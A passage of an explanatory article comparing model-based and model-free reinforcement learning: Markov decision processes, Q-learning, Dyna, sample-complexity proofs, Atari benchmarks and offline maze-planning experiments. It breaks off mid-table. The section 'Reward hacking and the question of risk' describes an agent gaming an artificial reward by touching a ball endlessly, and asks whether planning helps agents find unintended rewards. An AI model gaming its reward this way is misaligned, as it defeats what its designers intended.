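# How model-based and model-free reinforcement learning agents find plans they have never tried

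## Learning by trial and planning with a model

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program to make a series of decisions. The program, called an agent, observes its situation and takes an action, and the training process returns a reward, a number that rates the latest step. Over many attempts, the training process adjusts the agent to increase the total reward. These methods have produced strong players of board games and video games, and developers now also use them to train language models.

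An agent can find a good course of action in two ways. In model-free learning, it tries actions in the real environment and comes to favour those that worked well. Each attempt is called a trial. The agent can instead plan with a world model, which predicts what each action will lead to. Planning means comparing courses of action by their predicted consequences before taking any of them. Methods that use a world model are called model-based learning.

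The difference matters partly because trials can be slow and expensive. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, cites a robot hand that needed 100 years of simulated data to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube. The difference also matters because an agent that plans can carry out a novel plan, a sequence of actions it has never carried out before, so its designers may have no earlier trial to predict it from.

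### The Markov decision process

Both ways of learning start from the same mathematical description of a task, the Markov decision process. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018) define it in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T, a reward function R, a distribution of starting states and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. A state is a full description of the agent's situation, such as the position of every piece on a board. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R gives the reward for the step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The assumption fails for a robot in a maze that sees only the wall in front of it, because two places can look alike. Designers often fix this by including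 the agent's recent observations in the state.

A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. To compare policies one needs a measure of success over a whole episode, that is, a run from a starting state to an end. This measure is the return:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next step, and so on. The formula adds up the rewards from now on, multiplying each by γ once for every step of delay. Murphy calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a reason to take the shorter route. If γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Delay does not reduce a reward when γ = 1, so an agent that is sure to reach its goal eventually has no reason to take the shorter route.

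The value function, or critic, is the return to expect. It comes in two forms:

Vπ(s) = E[ G | start in s, follow π ]

Qπ(s, a) = E[ G | start in s, take action a, then follow π ]

E stands for the average over all chance outcomes. V is how well the agent can expect to do from the current state, and Q is how well it can expect to do if it takes action a next. Once an agent has correct Q-values for the best policy, it can act well without looking ahead by taking the action with the highest Q in each state, because that single stored number sums up all the later consequences of the action. A model-free agent can therefore take long-term consequences into account, but it has to learn its Q-values from rewards it has actually received.

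### Two updates and the data they consume

The return equals the immediate reward plus γ times the return from the next state. The best achievable value of a state therefore equals the largest available sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. This relation is called the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Q-learning, a standard model-free method, and value iteration, a standard planning method, both start from rough guesses of these values and apply the relation repeatedly until the guesses are consistent with one another.

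| | One-step Q-learning | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Update | Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η·[ r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ], with the maximum over the next actions a′ | V(s) ← max [ R(s, a) + γ·Σ T(s, a, s′)·V(s′) ], with the maximum over actions a and the sum over next states s′ |
| Data for one update | One experienced step: s, a, the reward r and the next state s′ | The rewards and transition probabilities of every action in s |
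| Where the data come from | Trials | A world model |

The term in square brackets in the Q-learning update is the error, the difference between the old estimate and a new one that uses the latest step. The learning rate η (eta) sets how far the estimate moves towards the new one; at η = 1 it moves all the way. The formula doesn't include the transition probabilities, and the agent doesn't need them because likely outcomes occur more often in its experience. The agent has to try a variety of actions, so a common method is to take the action with the highest Q most of the time and a random action with some small probability. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever and η shrinks at a suitable rate, a table of Q-values converges to the correct values.

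Value iteration needs no experience once it has a model. Each sweep through the states multiplies the largest remaining error by at most the discount factor γ. However, the model must cover every state, and the number of states grows so quickly as situations are described in more detail that exact calculation becomes infeasible.

Moerland and colleagues distinguish planning with a model from learning by trial by the agent's access to the environment's dynamics. A model gives reversible access, so the agent can query any action in any state, in any order, and return to the same state any number of times. In the real environment, the agent has to continue from the state its last action led to.

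A designer may supply the model, as with the rules of a board game, or the agent may learn it. In a small task, the agent can learn it by counting. It estimates T(s, a, s′) as the number of times action a in state s led to s′, divided by the number of times it took a in s. If it tried a door ten times and got through eight times, the estimate is 0.8. An agent can build a world model from the same steps that Q-learning learns from, so two agents with the same experience may differ only in how they use it.

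### A path of five steps

In a simple example, five rooms, A to E, stand in a row, with a goal behind room E. In each room the agent can go on or stop. Going on from E to the goal gives a reward of 1, and every other action gives 0. Stopping ends the trial. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 1 and all values start at 0.

The agent has had five trials, each one move long. In the first it moved from room A to room B, in the second from B to C, and so on, until in the last it moved from E to the goal. It has made each of the five moves once but has never made two of them in a row.

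Q-learning gets little out of this. When the agent moved from A to B, room B still had a value of 0, so the update for A came to 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0. The same happened in B, C and D. Only the move from E to the goal left a trace. Now let the agent repeat the same five trials in the same order, without storing any of its experience:

| Pass | Going on from A | from B | from C | from D | from E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
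| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The value moves back one room per pass. The first move gets its value only in the 21st trial, at the start of the fifth pass, and until then the agent in room A chooses at random between going on and stopping. Murphy gives a smaller example with the same discount and learning rate, a corridor of three rooms, where the values 1, 0.9 and 0.81 appear after the first, second and third episodes.

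A planner with the same first five trials counts its observations and gets a model in which every move leads on with probability 1. (One observation per move is thin evidence, but in this world the conclusion happens to be right.) It can then add up the rewards along the whole path in its model:

0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 0 + 0.9³ × 0 + 0.9⁴ × 1 = 0.656

Stopping in A is worth 0, so the agent goes on. It needs only the first five trials to reach the goal the first time it walks the path.

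If the planner uses value iteration instead of adding up a path, it produces exactly the table above, row by row. The value still travels back one room at a time, but each row takes one sweep of computation instead of the five trials Q-learning needed. The model here lets the agent do the same arithmetic with less experience.

The size of the gap depends on the order of the trials and the learning method. If the five trials had come in the opposite order, starting with the move from E to the goal, Q-learning would have filled the whole bottom row in a single pass. Some model-free methods add up several real rewards before they use an estimate. These can credit the first move after one complete walk, but they need that walk, and this agent has not had one. Monte Carlo estimation, which only averages the returns of whole trials, would do worst because every trial that began in A ended with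 no reward. It would rate the first move at 0 however often the trials were repeated. An agent that stores its steps and replays them can also carry the value back without new trials, so stored experience is a partial substitute for a model.

After 21 trials, one-step Q-learning does prefer to go on in every room, and an agent that then starts in A will walk a path it has never walked. It can combine separate experiences because the value of room B estimates the reward that can follow B. So a new plan does not prove that an agent has a world model, and the number of trials that came before the plan is better evidence.

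### Two uses of a world model

Definitions of a world model range from narrow to very wide. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in model-based reinforcement learning the term often means a learned transition function together with a reward predictor, while elsewhere in AI it can mean a general-purpose simulator. Course slides from McGill University (2026) define it as "anything the agent can use to predict how the environment will respond". An agent can use such a predictor at two different times.

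A model-based agent can use its model at decision time. Before each action, it searches through possible futures from its present state, scores them by predicted return, and takes the first action of the best one. It then observes the state it actually reached and searches again. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 study of planning agents, cites the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned its own model of the games it played.

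The agent can also use the model between decisions, generating imagined experience and training its policy or critic on it. Researchers call this background planning. In a simple version from McGill University teaching material (2022), the agent picks a state and an action at random, uses the model to produce a reward and a next state, applies the ordinary Q-learning update to the result, and repeats. In the five rooms, this procedure would fill in the bottom row of the table while the agent stood still. Under the usual conditions, it converges to the best policy for the model, which is the best policy for the world only if the model is right. Zidan and colleagues describe the Dreamer agents, which learn complex behaviour from imagined experience.

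Decision-time planning is much slower per action, as Murphy points out, but it adapts more easily. An agent can train a world model on experience without rewards and later use it with any reward function it is given. Suppose the designers of the five rooms announce that stopping in room C now gives a reward of 2. A planner in room A can immediately recompute that moving twice and stopping is worth 0.9² × 2 = 1.62, compared with 0.656 for going to the end of the corridor. A policy trained on imagined experience needs more imagined practice before it changes. The Q-learning agent keeps walking past C until a trial happens to end there and later updates carry the new value back to the earlier rooms.

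Many systems combine the two uses by searching a few steps ahead and using a learned critic to estimate the rest. Room D is three steps from A, so if the critic's value for D is 0.9, the search discounts it to 0.9³ × 0.9 = 0.656. This matches the full calculation but takes less searching. Moerland and colleagues reserve the name "model-based reinforcement learning" for methods that have both a model and a learned policy or value function, though many writers use the term more loosely. The boundary with model-free learning is also blurry, since a network with no explicit world model may still learn to plan internally.

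### Three kinds of novelty

"The agent did something it had never done before" can describe quite different achievements, and they ask different things of a model.

The least demanding kind of new plan puts familiar steps in a new order, as in the five rooms. The agent has already seen the result of each move. A table of counts is enough to find such a plan, and ordinary Q-learning can also find it with more trials.

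An agent may also take a step it has never tried because that step resembles ones it has taken. Suppose room C has a side door that the agent has never opened. A table of counts has no entry for that door, so the formula divides zero by zero. To let the model generalise, designers replace the table with a function that treats similar cases alike, usually a neural network. If other doors in the building opened onto the next room, such a model will predict that this one does too. A model-free critic can also generalise, and may assign a high value to an unfamiliar room that looks like a rewarding one. But the critic predicts only return, while the model predicts what happens next, so a planner can chain the model's predictions into a longer course of action.

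In the remaining kind, the agent acts to get a reward that it has never received but that its model predicts. Q-learning in the five rooms cannot do this, because its updates are all 0 until it receives a nonzero reward. A planner can do it if its reward function returns a high number for an imagined state. The designers may have supplied that function, as with the announcement about room C, or it may be a learned predictor that extrapolates beyond the rewards in its training data. In that case the agent's behaviour depends on the extrapolation, which the designers may never have checked.

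A single plan can involve all of these. Distinguishing them still helps when interpreting an experiment, because success at reordering familiar steps is weak evidence that an agent would pursue a reward it has never had.

### Reward hacking and the question of risk

Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. Murphy's example is a football-playing agent that receives an artificial reward for touching the ball. It might learn to touch the ball repeatedly instead of trying to win. Suppose a touch earns a reward of 0.1 and is possible every second step, while a goal earns 1, is twenty steps away and ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, the goal is worth about 0.82 and endless touching about 5. The learning algorithm has correctly maximised a reward function that failed to capture what the designers wanted.

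Trial and error can find this trick because each touch is rewarded immediately and random movement will eventually produce one. Strategies that begin with a long unrewarded stretch are harder to find this way. An agent that randomly chooses whether to continue or stop reaches the goal from room A once in 32 trials; with twenty rooms in the row, it would succeed about once in a million. A planner with a correct model can reach the goal on its first attempt, whether the designers wanted that goal or overlooked it.

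This does not settle whether foresight, which means choosing the present action by its predicted later consequences, makes unintended behaviour more likely. Foresight also helps an agent find intended strategies sooner. Planning will not lead the agent to an unintended reward that its model fails to predict, and a model-free agent may find the same strategy anyway if it trains for enough millions of trials. Experiments need to test whether, with the same task and reward function, foresight lets an agent reach an unintended strategy that trial and error would miss or reach only slowly.

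## How many trials a model saves: mazes, proofs and Atari games

Trial and error reaches many of the same strategies as planning, but later. Some of the oldest measurements of this delay come from rats. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik sent rats through a maze once a day. One group found food in the goal box every day, while another found food there only from day 11. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, by day 12 the late group had had one rewarded trial and did as well as the group that had had eleven, and the two groups performed equally well from then on.

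Psychologists call this latent learning, because what the rats had learned did not show in their behaviour until there was food to find. One-step Q-learning cannot reproduce it. As in the five rooms, trials without reward leave every value at 0, and the first rewarded trial changes only the value of the last move. In a maze with 14 junctions, such an agent would need at least 14 rewarded trials before any value reached the start. An agent that had spent the first ten days building a world model could carry the value of the food back to the start in a single round of planning. Both groups had spent the same number of days in the maze, though, so the late group needed fewer rewarded trials but not fewer trials in total.

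Tolman concluded that rats form a "cognitive map" of their surroundings, but latent learning does not require a map that works like a planner's model. In *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) reproduced the effect in a simulated maze with a method between model-free and model-based learning. For each state and action, the agent stores how often it can expect to visit every other state afterwards, with later visits counting for less. To get a Q-value, it multiplies each number by the reward in that state and adds up the results. In the five rooms, an agent that always moves on to the next room would store 0.9⁴ = 0.656 for reaching the goal from room A. As soon as it learns that the goal gives a reward of 1, it can calculate a Q-value of 0.656 for its first move without searching through future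 moves.

The stored numbers depend on how the agent behaved while it explored. If it chose at random between going on and stopping, the number for the goal would be 0.656/16 = 0.041, because each of four more moves would go the right way only half the time. This may explain why, in the animal experiments, rats whose unrewarded trials ended at the future food site later learned faster than rats that the experimenters removed from arbitrary places, and why these learned faster than rats that had not explored at all. The simulated agents of Menezes and colleagues, which had 50 trials without reward and then 50 with it, also learned fastest when their exploration had led to the future goal.

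Tolman's best-known evidence that rats can work out a new route is weaker. In his "Sunburst" maze, the experimenters blocked a familiar roundabout path and offered the rats a fan of new ones, and 19 of 53 rats chose the path that led straight to the food site. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviewed 47 experiments of this type with rats, monkeys and humans, and found that subjects chose the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of them. Tolman and others tested latent learning in different mazes, so this result doesn't weaken the evidence for it, but it does mean that learning a layout and inferring an untried path through it are separate abilities.

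### Dyna: learning from real and imagined steps

A program makes the same comparison cleaner, because a designer can switch its planning on and off. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, presented a family of agents called Dyna that learn from real steps and from imagined ones with the same update rule. The version based on Q-learning, Dyna-Q, works as follows:

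1. The agent takes an action in the real environment, usually the one with the highest Q-value and occasionally a random one.
2. It applies the Q-learning update to the reward and next state it observed.
3. It records that reward and next state in its model, under the state and action that led to them.
4. It picks at random a state it has visited before and an action it has taken there, looks up the recorded outcome and applies the Q-learning update to that. It does this n times and then returns to the first step.

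With n = 0, the agent is an ordinary Q-learner. The standard test is a small maze with 47 open squares, where the agent gets a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else.

| Planning steps per real step | Episodes until the agent takes a near-shortest route |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 25 |
| 5 | about 5 |
| 50 | about 3 |

All three agents need about 1,700 steps to reach the goal in the first episode. The model does not help yet because it contains no reward. After that episode, only the last move before the goal has a positive value. Without planning, each further episode adds roughly one move to the known route. With 50 planning steps, positive values spread back through the recorded squares while the agent is still wandering near the start in its second episode. By the end of that episode, they cover almost the whole maze.

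Going from 0 to 5 planning steps saves about 20 episodes, but going from 5 to 50 saves only about two more and takes ten times the computing. The Q-learner looks especially slow here because it passes value back only one step at a time. A model-free method that adds up several real rewards would need fewer episodes.

A larger maze shows the price in computing. Kaelbling (1996), in *Dyna*, compared three methods on a grid of 3,277 squares:

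| Method | Real steps | Updates per real step | Total updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 531,000 | 1 | 531,000 |
| Dyna | 62,000 | about 49 | 3.06 million |
| Prioritized sweeping | 28,000 | about 36 | 1.01 million |

Dyna took about one-ninth as many real steps as Q-learning and did nearly six times as many updates. Many of those updates changed nothing because they were between two squares whose values were both 0. Prioritized sweeping is a form of Dyna that avoids this by working backwards. When the value of a square changes, the agent next updates the squares that lead into it, starting with those whose values would change most. It took one-nineteenth as many real steps as Q-learning and did about twice as many updates.

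Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how long a real step takes. For a robot that takes one second per move, 531,000 steps is about six days of continuous running and 28,000 steps is under eight hours, while a computer can do a million table updates in very little time. In a simulated game that runs thousands of steps per second, saving the same number of steps may not justify the extra computation.

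### The shortcut that was not in the model

The agent in these mazes starts with an empty model and fills it with correct entries. Sutton also tested what happens when the maze changes and the entries become wrong.

In one experiment, the agents had 1,000 steps to learn a short route. The experimenter then blocked it and opened a longer one on the other side of the barrier. The Dyna-Q agents kept walking into the new obstacle for a while, but each collision corrected an entry in the model, and after about 800 steps they reliably found the longer route. When a model overestimates the available reward, the error tends to correct itself, because the agent tries to get that reward and discovers that the model was wrong.

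The opposite change caused more trouble. The agents first learned a long route around the barrier, and after 3,000 steps a shortcut opened without affecting the old route. The ordinary Dyna-Q agent never used it. Its model still had a wall where the opening now was, and because the old route still worked as predicted, the agent didn't discover the mistake. More planning made things worse by strengthening its preference for the long route. Its occasional random actions were little help, because it would have needed many in a row in the right direction to find the shortcut.

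Sutton's remedy was to reward the agent for checking. The improved agent, Dyna-Q+, keeps count of how many steps have passed since it last tried each action in each state. In the planning updates it adds a bonus to the reward:

imagined reward = r + κ·√τ

Here τ (tau) is the number of steps since the agent last tried the action in the real maze, and κ (kappa) is a small constant. With κ = 0.001, an action untried for 100 steps gets a bonus of 0.01, and one untried for 10,000 steps gets 0.1. The agent may also imagine actions it has never taken, which it assumes will leave it where it is with no reward. Planning treats the bonus like any other reward and carries it back through the model, so the agent can plan a long journey just to test a distant wall. Dyna-Q+ was the only agent in the experiment that found the shortcut.

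Dyna-Q+ collected reward at a slightly lower rate in the 3,000 steps before the shortcut opened because it kept leaving the best route to check other routes. Sutton noted that it would eventually do worse than the agent without a bonus in a world that never changes.

Exploration remains important with much larger models. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, built an agent that learns a neural-network model from scratch and scores each plan by the reward it predicts and how much the agent should learn about its model by trying the plan. They tested it on four control problems in which reward is rare, such as swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there. The agent started with the reward function but had to learn how its actions moved the pendulum. In its tenth episode, it kept the pendulum upright 75% of the time and a pole on a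 moving cart upright 89% of the time. On both problems it outperformed two established model-based methods, PETS and MBPO, and a model-free one, SAC.

Then they removed the credit for information from the score. With the same model and planner, the agent failed to reach the goal in its tenth episode on three of the four problems, although an agent acting at random did reach it. If the model predicts no reward anywhere, the planner has no basis for choosing between plans, and the agent may settle into behaviour from which it learns less than it would by moving at random. The saving in trials therefore comes from combining a model with a way of collecting the right data for it.

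### What the proofs establish

Mazes are single examples. For agents that store their estimates in tables, researchers have worked out how many samples different methods need in the worst case. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, settled the number for Q-learning. They assume a simulator that, on request, returns a randomly drawn next state for any state and action. The agent must estimate every Q-value to within an error ε (epsilon). The planner draws a fixed number of samples for each state and action, builds its model from the counts and plans with that. Plain Q-learning makes one update from each sample and then discards it. With |S| states and |A| actions, the numbers of samples grow as follows:

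Planning on estimated transitions: |S|·|A| / ((1 − γ)³·ε²)

Plain Q-learning: |S|·|A| / ((1 − γ)⁴·ε²)

Both formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. It is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so at γ = 0.99 Q-learning can need about 100 times as many samples as planning. In the worst case, the number of samples any method needs grows at least as fast as the third power of this quantity. Li and colleagues constructed a task with only four states and two actions on which Q-learning's sample count grows as the fourth power, so a tighter proof could not lower its worst-case exponent.

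The extra factor comes from the maximum in the Q-learning update. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The larger of the two estimates is 1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, which averages to 0.5. The agent therefore overrates the state and passes the error back to earlier states. A planner also takes maxima over uncertain estimates, but only after it has averaged all its samples, when the noise is smallest. If each state offers only one action, there is no maximum to take, and the same paper proves that the model-free method then also needs only the third power.

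This suggests that the gap depends less on having a model than on how carefully the agent averages, and another result confirms it. Martin Wainwright's variance-reduced Q-learning periodically uses a large batch of samples to estimate the average update very precisely, then uses later samples only to correct for what has changed since. It stores no transition probabilities, and it reaches the third power. In the tabular case, a planner therefore beats plain Q-learning but has no proven advantage over the best model-free method.

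A model-based method can need far fewer trials when the task has a structure that a model can express and a value function cannot. *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) proves that on some tasks a model-based method needs a number of samples that grows polynomially with the length of the episode, while every model-free method needs exponentially many. In these tasks, a state consists of many variables, each of which depends on only a few others, so a short set of rules describes the dynamics even though the number of states is enormous. If the number of samples doubles with every step, an episode of 20 steps requires about a million.

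This result depends on defining a method as "model-free" if the only information it receives about a state is the scores that its candidate value functions assign to that state. Such a method cannot distinguish two states with the same scores, even if they lead to different places. A modern model-free agent with a neural network receives the full screen image or sensor reading, so the theorem does not show that such an agent must fail. It does show that value functions can discard information about the dynamics that a planner would need.

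A model also has an advantage when the reward is not known in advance, as with Tolman's rats. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) analyses an agent that first explores without any reward and stores the transitions it sees. The agent is then given a reward function and must compute a good policy without taking another step in the environment. The paper proves that a single round of exploration can serve any number of arbitrary reward functions. The number of exploratory episodes grows with |S|²·|A|, compared with |S|·|A| when the agent knows the reward from the start, and the paper also proves that no method can avoid the extra factor of |S|. In a task with 1,000 states, preparing for every possible reward may thus take up to 1,000 times as many episodes as learning to pursue one. This would be wasteful for a single reward, but the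 exploration is done only once, so designers can later change the reward or replace a badly specified one without further exploration.

### Two hours of Atari

None of these bounds covers a neural network that learns from images. For such networks, researchers have mostly relied on a shared test of 26 Atari 2600 video games, in which the agent may take 100,000 actions per game. Since each action lasts four frames and the console shows 60 frames per second, this amounts to about an hour and fifty minutes of play. Earlier agents had typically trained on 200 million frames per game, or more than five weeks of continuous play.

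Researchers report Atari scores on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the score of a human tester who had practised each game for about two hours. The median gives a better idea of a typical game than the mean, which can mislead because a program scores many times higher than a person in a few games.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced the test and an agent called SimPLe. SimPLe trains a network to predict the next screen and reward from recent screens and the chosen action. It then practises inside this predictor, returns to the real game for more data, and repeats. It takes about 15 million imagined actions in addition to its 100,000 real ones. Its mean score was 44% and its median 14%, well ahead of the model-free agents its designers compared it with, which looked like good evidence that learning a world model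 helps.

Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides disputed that conclusion the same year in *When to Use Parametric Models in Reinforcement Learning?* Many model-free agents store past steps in a memory and repeatedly train on random samples from it, a technique called experience replay. The memory holds what actually followed each recorded action, while a learned model predicts it with some error. If an agent uses its model only for situations it has already met, as Dyna-Q does, the model adds little to the memory. Dyna-Q's table in the 47-square maze is itself such a memory, since it just returns the last recorded outcome. The difference between 25 episodes and three therefore measures the benefit of reusing experience.

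The model-free agents in the earlier comparison had settings meant for hundreds of millions of frames, and they replayed each step only a few times. To support their argument, Van Hasselt and his co-authors made one of these agents, Rainbow, train after every action instead of every fourth, and changed some other settings. The new version had a median of 16%, slightly above SimPLe's 14%, with far fewer training samples than SimPLe had drawn from its model. Its mean was lower than SimPLe's, at 29%, so SimPLe kept an advantage in some games. But a large part of SimPLe's original lead had come from the model-free agents making less use of their data.

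In the proofs, too, plain Q-learning needs more samples than a planner because it discards each sample after one update. An agent that stored all its samples in a table and replayed them until its values stopped changing would reach exactly the values a planner computes from the counts, because the stored samples contain the same counts.

Model-based agents then moved well ahead. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first agent to exceed the human score in the median game on this test. It builds on MuZero, which chooses its moves by searching a tree of imagined futures. With so little data, MuZero scored a mean of 56% and a median of 23%. EfficientZero kept the search and raised these to 194% and 109%. Its most important addition was to train the model so that the state it predicts after an action matches the state the network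 computes from the actual next screen. Without this, the mean fell to 88%. With two hours of data, rewards alone were evidently too sparse to train a good model, and searching with a poor model helped little.

Two years later a model-free agent called BBF caught up (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, *Bigger, Better, Faster*, 2023). It uses a much larger network than earlier model-free agents and makes eight training updates for each action. Each update uses 32 stored steps, so BBF trains on every step about 256 times on average, compared with about eight for the original Atari agents. This much repetition would normally make a network overfit to its early experience, so BBF partly resets its network at regular intervals.

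| Agent | Use of a world model | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe, 2019 | Trains its policy on imagined play | 44% | 14% |
| Rainbow with more replay, 2019 | None | 29% | 16% |
| EfficientZero, 2021 | Searches before each action | 194% | 109% |
| BBF, 2023 | None when acting | 225% | 92% |
| EfficientZero V2, 2024 | Searches before each action | 243% | 129% |

BBF has a higher mean than the original EfficientZero but a lower median. Their averages over the middle half of the results are nearly equal. EfficientZero took about seven hours on four graphics processors to learn one game, and BBF's designers estimated that their agent cut the running time to a quarter or less.

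BBF is not a clear example of a model-free agent, though, because during training its network also learns to predict its own future internal states from the actions taken. The agent never uses these predictions to compare actions or generate imagined play. They only help the network form a better description of the screen, much as the added training signal does in EfficientZero. Learning to predict thus seems to help an agent with little data even when the agent does no planning.

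Later results do not clearly favour one design. In 2024, EfficientZero V2, from Wang, Liu and colleagues, exceeded both BBF's mean and its median. In 2025, Burchi and Timofte reported a mean of 162% for TWISTER, an agent that learns entirely from imagined play and does not search before it acts. That is nearly four times the mean of SimPLe, which takes the same general approach, but still below BBF's. On this benchmark, scores differ far more between good and bad versions of either approach than between the best versions of each.

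### Where planning still helps

*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2020 by Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, examines how planning contributes to the performance of a single agent, MuZero. Comparing different agents cannot show how much of a score is due to planning, because they differ in many other ways. The study used eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small board. During training, MuZero's search picks the moves, which determines what data the agent collects, and supplies improved targets for the policy to imitate. After training, either the search or the policy alone can choose the moves.

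Most of the benefit of search came during training. Once the policy had learned from the search, searching again at test time usually added little. Looking a few steps ahead also did about as well as searching deeply, except in the tasks that demanded the most reasoning. For many tasks, then, planning is useful mainly for training the policy, and a trained agent may act on what it learned from planning without planning again.

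These tests all favour replay because the agent trains and plays in the same game with the same reward, so its memory gradually fills with situations it will meet again. A model-free agent that reuses its experience heavily can get much of the benefit of a model here. It can also sometimes adapt to a change of reward. If the designers of the five rooms put a reward of 2 on stopping in room C, the agent could relabel its stored steps and train on them again, provided that someone supplies the new reward function and the agent has stopped in C before.

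But a memory has no entry for an action the agent has never taken, such as opening the side door in room C, whereas a model that generalises can still predict the result. Replay changes the agent's behaviour only after retraining, while a planner can change it at once. Van Hasselt and his co-authors themselves named planning for the immediate decision as a use of models that replay does not cover. Both advantages should matter most when an agent faces a layout or task it has not practised. Hamrick and colleagues found, though, that planning alone was not enough for strong performance in unfamiliar mazes, because the search relied on a model and a value function trained on earlier mazes.

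## Solving a new task without practice: three experiments

The Atari test scores an agent on the same game it has practised. In a harder test, designers train an agent in one set of situations and then give it a task it has never carried out. Three groups published such tests in 2025. One used recorded journeys through mazes, another used a small game whose training levels never contained a certain combination of objects, and the third used Minecraft. The tests differ in what is new to the agent. It may have to take familiar steps in a new order, try a new step that resembles familiar ones, or pursue a reward it has never received.

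### One planner and five model-free methods

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a planner with five model-free methods. All six learned only from recordings of a dot moving around a simple building, without rewards and without being able to act during training. The researchers made 23 such datasets, which differed in size, the length of each recording, how purposefully the dot moved and the layouts it moved through. The agents acted for the first time in the test, so everything they did there was strictly speaking a novel plan, and it is more useful to ask how far each task was from the recordings.

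The planner, PLDM (Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model), has two neural networks. An encoder turns an image of the building into a latent state, a list of numbers that describes the image. A predictor takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state. Training reduces the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder computes from the image that actually came next. With this objective alone, the encoder could give every image the same numbers, which would make every prediction perfect but useless. The training objective therefore includes additional terms that force the latent states to vary and require another network to work out the action from two successive latent states.

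At test time the agent receives an image of the goal, which the encoder turns into a latent state z_goal. For any proposed sequence of H actions, the predictor computes the latent states ẑ₁ to ẑ_H that should follow, and the planner adds up their distances from the goal:

cost = ‖z_goal − ẑ₁‖ + ‖z_goal − ẑ₂‖ + … + ‖z_goal − ẑ_H‖

Every step adds a penalty, so a plan that arrives sooner usually has a lower total. The planner generates many random sequences and combines them into one plan, giving more weight to those with lower totals. The agent carries out the start of this plan, looks at the new image and plans again. It replanned after every step in the simplest building and after every fourth step in the mazes. Each new plan starts from a real image, so prediction errors do not build up over a whole journey.

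The cost does the job of a reward function that the designers supply.

The maze experiment tested the agents on new layouts. Each maze was a four-by-four grid of cells with randomly placed walls. The agents learned from a million recorded steps of the dot moving under random pushes in 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes, then had to reach goals in 40 new mazes. All six agents saw the maze from above, so the model-free methods also had the information they needed. Only PLDM reliably reached its goals, and it did so even with recordings from just five mazes. The other methods did worse the more a test maze differed from the nearest training maze. When training and testing took place in one fixed maze, all six succeeded at least 97% of the time, so the other five failed in the new mazes because the layout had changed.

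A likely reason is that the predictor learns how a push moves the dot and a wall stops it, which is the same in every maze. The best direction at a given spot depends on the whole layout, so a policy that has learned routes through five mazes has learned little that applies to a sixth. The network's design may also have helped. In the mazes, PLDM's predictor applies the same small filters to every part of the map, so what it learns at one wall applies at others. The agent had to move through places it had never seen, but it could predict the results of its steps there because those places resembled ones in the recordings.

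Another test reversed the goal. A second dot chased the agent along the shortest path, and the agent had to stay away from it for 100 steps. For PLDM, the researchers negated the cost, so that the planner looked for actions that would take the agent as far as possible from the pursuer, and did no further training. Four of the five model-free methods could not attempt the task because their policies accept only a destination. The fifth, HILP, has a policy that moves in any requested direction, so the researchers reversed the direction. PLDM escaped more often than HILP and kept a larger distance. Nothing in the agent's training had rewarded this objective, but the researchers specified it, so the experiment does not test whether an agent would extrapolate to a new reward by itself.

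PLDM also needed less data. With only a few thousand recorded steps, it reached almost half its goals, while the model-free methods did worse and HILP needed the most data. PLDM also did well with short recordings. The longest routes in the two-room building take about 90 steps, so a dataset of 16-step recordings contains no complete example of one. PLDM could still learn what each action does and combine actions into a full route when it planned. As in the five-room task, the agent had to take familiar steps in a new order. HILP also succeeded, but the other four model-free methods failed. They train on goals taken from later in the same recording, so they never train on a distant one.

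### The door that nobody had passed through

Other results from the same study count against the planner. In the two-room building, the agent has 200 steps to reach a goal on the other side of a wall with one door. When trained on long, purposeful recordings, about 35% of which pass through the door, PLDM had the lowest score of the six. The researchers then made a dataset of the same size, 3 million steps, in which every recording stayed inside one room.

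| Method | What it learns | Good recordings | No trip through the door |
|---|---|---|---|
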